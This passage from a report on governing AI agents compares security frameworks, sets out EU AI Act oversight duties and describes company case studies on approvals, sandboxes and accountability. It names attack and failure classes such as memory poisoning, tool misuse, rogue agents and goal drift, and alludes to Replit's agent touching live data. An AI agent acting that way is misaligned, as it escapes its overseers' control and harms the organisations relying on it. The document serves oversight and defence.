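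OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications for 2026. It includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, memory and context poisoning, cascading failures, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Because the list is organised by threat, it is more useful for finding attacks that a company has overlooked than for deciding who approves a payment or when an agent should be given more freedom.

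The table compares these texts. The NIST column covers only the ten practices.

| | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore's framework | NIST's ten practices | OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Check every request | Block tools outside the model | Technical controls in general | Tool misuse, privilege abuse |
| Sequences | Defined control flows, but no rules linking one action to another | Procedures built into the workflow, alerts on unusual paths | No separate practice | Cascading failures |
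| Memory | Monitoring, but nothing on who may write or on expiry | Limits on sharing, but little on who approves what an agent learns | No separate practice | Memory and context poisoning |
| Approval | Before high-impact actions, but nothing on testing approvers | Before risky or unusual actions, with audits of approvers | No separate practice | Misplaced trust in agents, but no approval process |
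| Later review | Logs, blocked actions, goal drift | Logs, audits, review of changes | Monitoring, evidence, checks before restarting | Rogue agents, but no review schedule |

The four texts agree most about individual actions and logs. They are weakest on sequences and memory, where an agent differs most from an ordinary program. A company that followed all four would still have to write its own rules for a payment that follows a change of bank details and for how its agent's notes should expire.

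### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its duties depend on what an organisation uses the system for, so two agents built on the same model can fall under different rules. An AI system counts as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding on public benefits. The second is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

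An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while an agent that pays a company's suppliers normally would not. A system that serves a listed purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

Four articles are most directly relevant to controlling a high-risk agent. The "provider" develops the system or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

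| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out where appropriate | Make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it |
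| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life |

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. For example, an employer whose recruitment agent began rejecting older applicants would have to take these steps without waiting for its next quarterly review.

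A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, if it bought a general office assistant and used it to rank applicants, it could take on the provider's duties for that use.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An approval gate is one way to provide this oversight, but it would be hard to call the oversight effective if people approved every request.

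None of the four articles deals specifically with combinations of individually permitted actions, or with who may write to an agent's memory. Article 15 comes closer on memory, because it requires providers to reduce the risk that a system that keeps learning will feed its own biased outputs into later work. The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for an agent with persistent memory. If an agent uses a note for two years, the record of where the note came from has to last at least as long.

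These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Papers written before the amendment usually give the old dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

### Written policies and enforced controls

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many organisations control their agents. Figures like those Zorz reported on sign-off and auditing often come from companies that sell governance products, so they are better treated as leads than as measurements unless the survey publishes its sample and questions. Even then, a manager who answers "we require approval for payments" might mean either that the harness blocks unapproved payments or that a policy document tells staff to check them.

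Salerno and colleagues describe their sample, but they asked individuals about their own habits, so their results can't show what share of organisations enforce their rules. Some respondents approved requests by default, which suggests that an organisation could truthfully report that it requires sign-off even though some of its staff never read the requests.

Case studies show more clearly what kind of control an organisation uses, and IMDA's framework includes several. The organisations took part to show good practice, and the case studies don't give error or incident rates before and after the controls. They are therefore better evidence of which controls organisations have chosen than of how well those controls work.

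OCBC, a large Singapore bank, uses agents in its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, to draft memos on the source of clients' wealth. The agents extract information from tax filings, company reports and property documents, then write and check a draft. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the work after the agents assess the financial documents, and again before the bank relies on the memo.

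OCBC wanted more consistent analysis and less manual work. Its design controls sequences of actions in the simplest way, by not letting the agents choose the overall workflow. This suits a memo that always has the same parts, but it gives up much of the flexibility that other organisations use agents for. The remaining risk is that a reviewer accepts a wrong memo, and the bank reports no figures on how often its reviewers find errors.

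GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. It limited the first phase to its own employees and to systems that gave little access to data and were not critical infrastructure. The agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP servers. GovTech wanted developers to benefit early while it prepared controls for riskier features.

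During the first phase, GovTech set up central logging, tested its safeguards with simulated attacks and built a route to an approved list of MCP servers. The second phase is extending access to other agencies and then to contractors. Developers can now choose a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without asking, so they have fewer approval requests to read. This is one of the few documented cases of an organisation replacing some approvals with an enforced limit. GovTech doesn't report whether developers now review the remaining requests more carefully.

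Dayos, a software company that sells business automation, replaced its own system for IT support requests with an agent. The company first scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
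| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to account codes | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The switch took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but Dayos doesn't say how often the agent made mistakes.

Password resets and access requests are not always fully reversible, although Dayos treats them that way in the first row. If an impostor requests a reset, the company can change the password again, but it can't take back the information the impostor has read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. The agent needs a separate check of who is asking, much as the invoice agent needs a phone call to the supplier.

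The pharmaceutical company MSD shows how a written policy can exist before the means to enforce it. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy, with more demanding reviews at the higher levels. It has decided that monitoring isn't enough for the highest levels, so it is building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, and it will not enable those levels until the layer is in place. An organisation that granted the autonomy first would have only its written policy to rely on until enforcement was ready.

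Some organisations add controls only after something has gone wrong, as Replit did when it separated its development and production databases. These controls usually address the failure that prompted them. Replit's change, for example, protects live data from direct edits by its agent, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending that data to the wrong person.

### Who answers for what an agent does

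An agent can't be disciplined, sued or made to compensate a supplier, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its actions. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations state in their policies who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors. They explain that this is difficult because, when several agents plan, look up information and act, each within a narrow role, it may be impossible to tell from scattered logs which of them caused a wrong payment. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

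IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent doesn't settle who is accountable, because someone has to answer for that agent too. A department is better, but its members may each assume that a colleague is watching. If an agent can move money, the company should name one person who is accountable for it.

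The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is responsible for whether the system is appropriate and whether people oversee it properly. A technology risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the system and manage changes to the model, and staff check each draft before using it. This arrangement covers drafts, which are easy to correct, but the invoice company could use a similar one for payments. Its head of accounts would be responsible for the payment process, including deciding which payments need approval. The technical team would be responsible for whether the harness enforces that decision, and the clerks for the checks assigned to them.

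Critics of such arrangements object that approval on paper can move blame from the people who designed a system to the person who clicked "yes". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who is blamed for a failure they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The evidence on approvals gives this objection considerable support. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. If a company gives a clerk 100 requests a day, shows only a bare command for each and then blames the clerk for approving a bad one, it is blaming the clerk for failing at a task that most people would fail. The record would show who approved the command and when, and the company might conclude that the fault lay with the employee rather than its controls. It would then have little reason to improve the approval step.

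If approvals didn't name anyone, each clerk could assume that someone else had phoned the supplier to confirm a new bank account. A named approver also gives investigators someone to question and the agent's other users someone who can stop the agent. The objection is therefore a reason to limit what an approver is responsible for, and to hold the people above the approver responsible for the rest.

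One fair rule is to hold clerks responsible only for the checks the company assigned them. A clerk should answer for recording a phone call to Harlow Paper that never took place, but not for being deceived after making the call and following the procedure. If clerks regularly approve planted false requests, the head of accounts has to answer for it, because only they can reduce the number of requests, add information to them or take the payment tool away from the agent.

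Similarly, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Overseers need that authority in practice as well as in law. An approver who is criticised for delaying payments, or who can't refuse one without a manager's permission, can't be said to control the agent, even if their name is on the approval.
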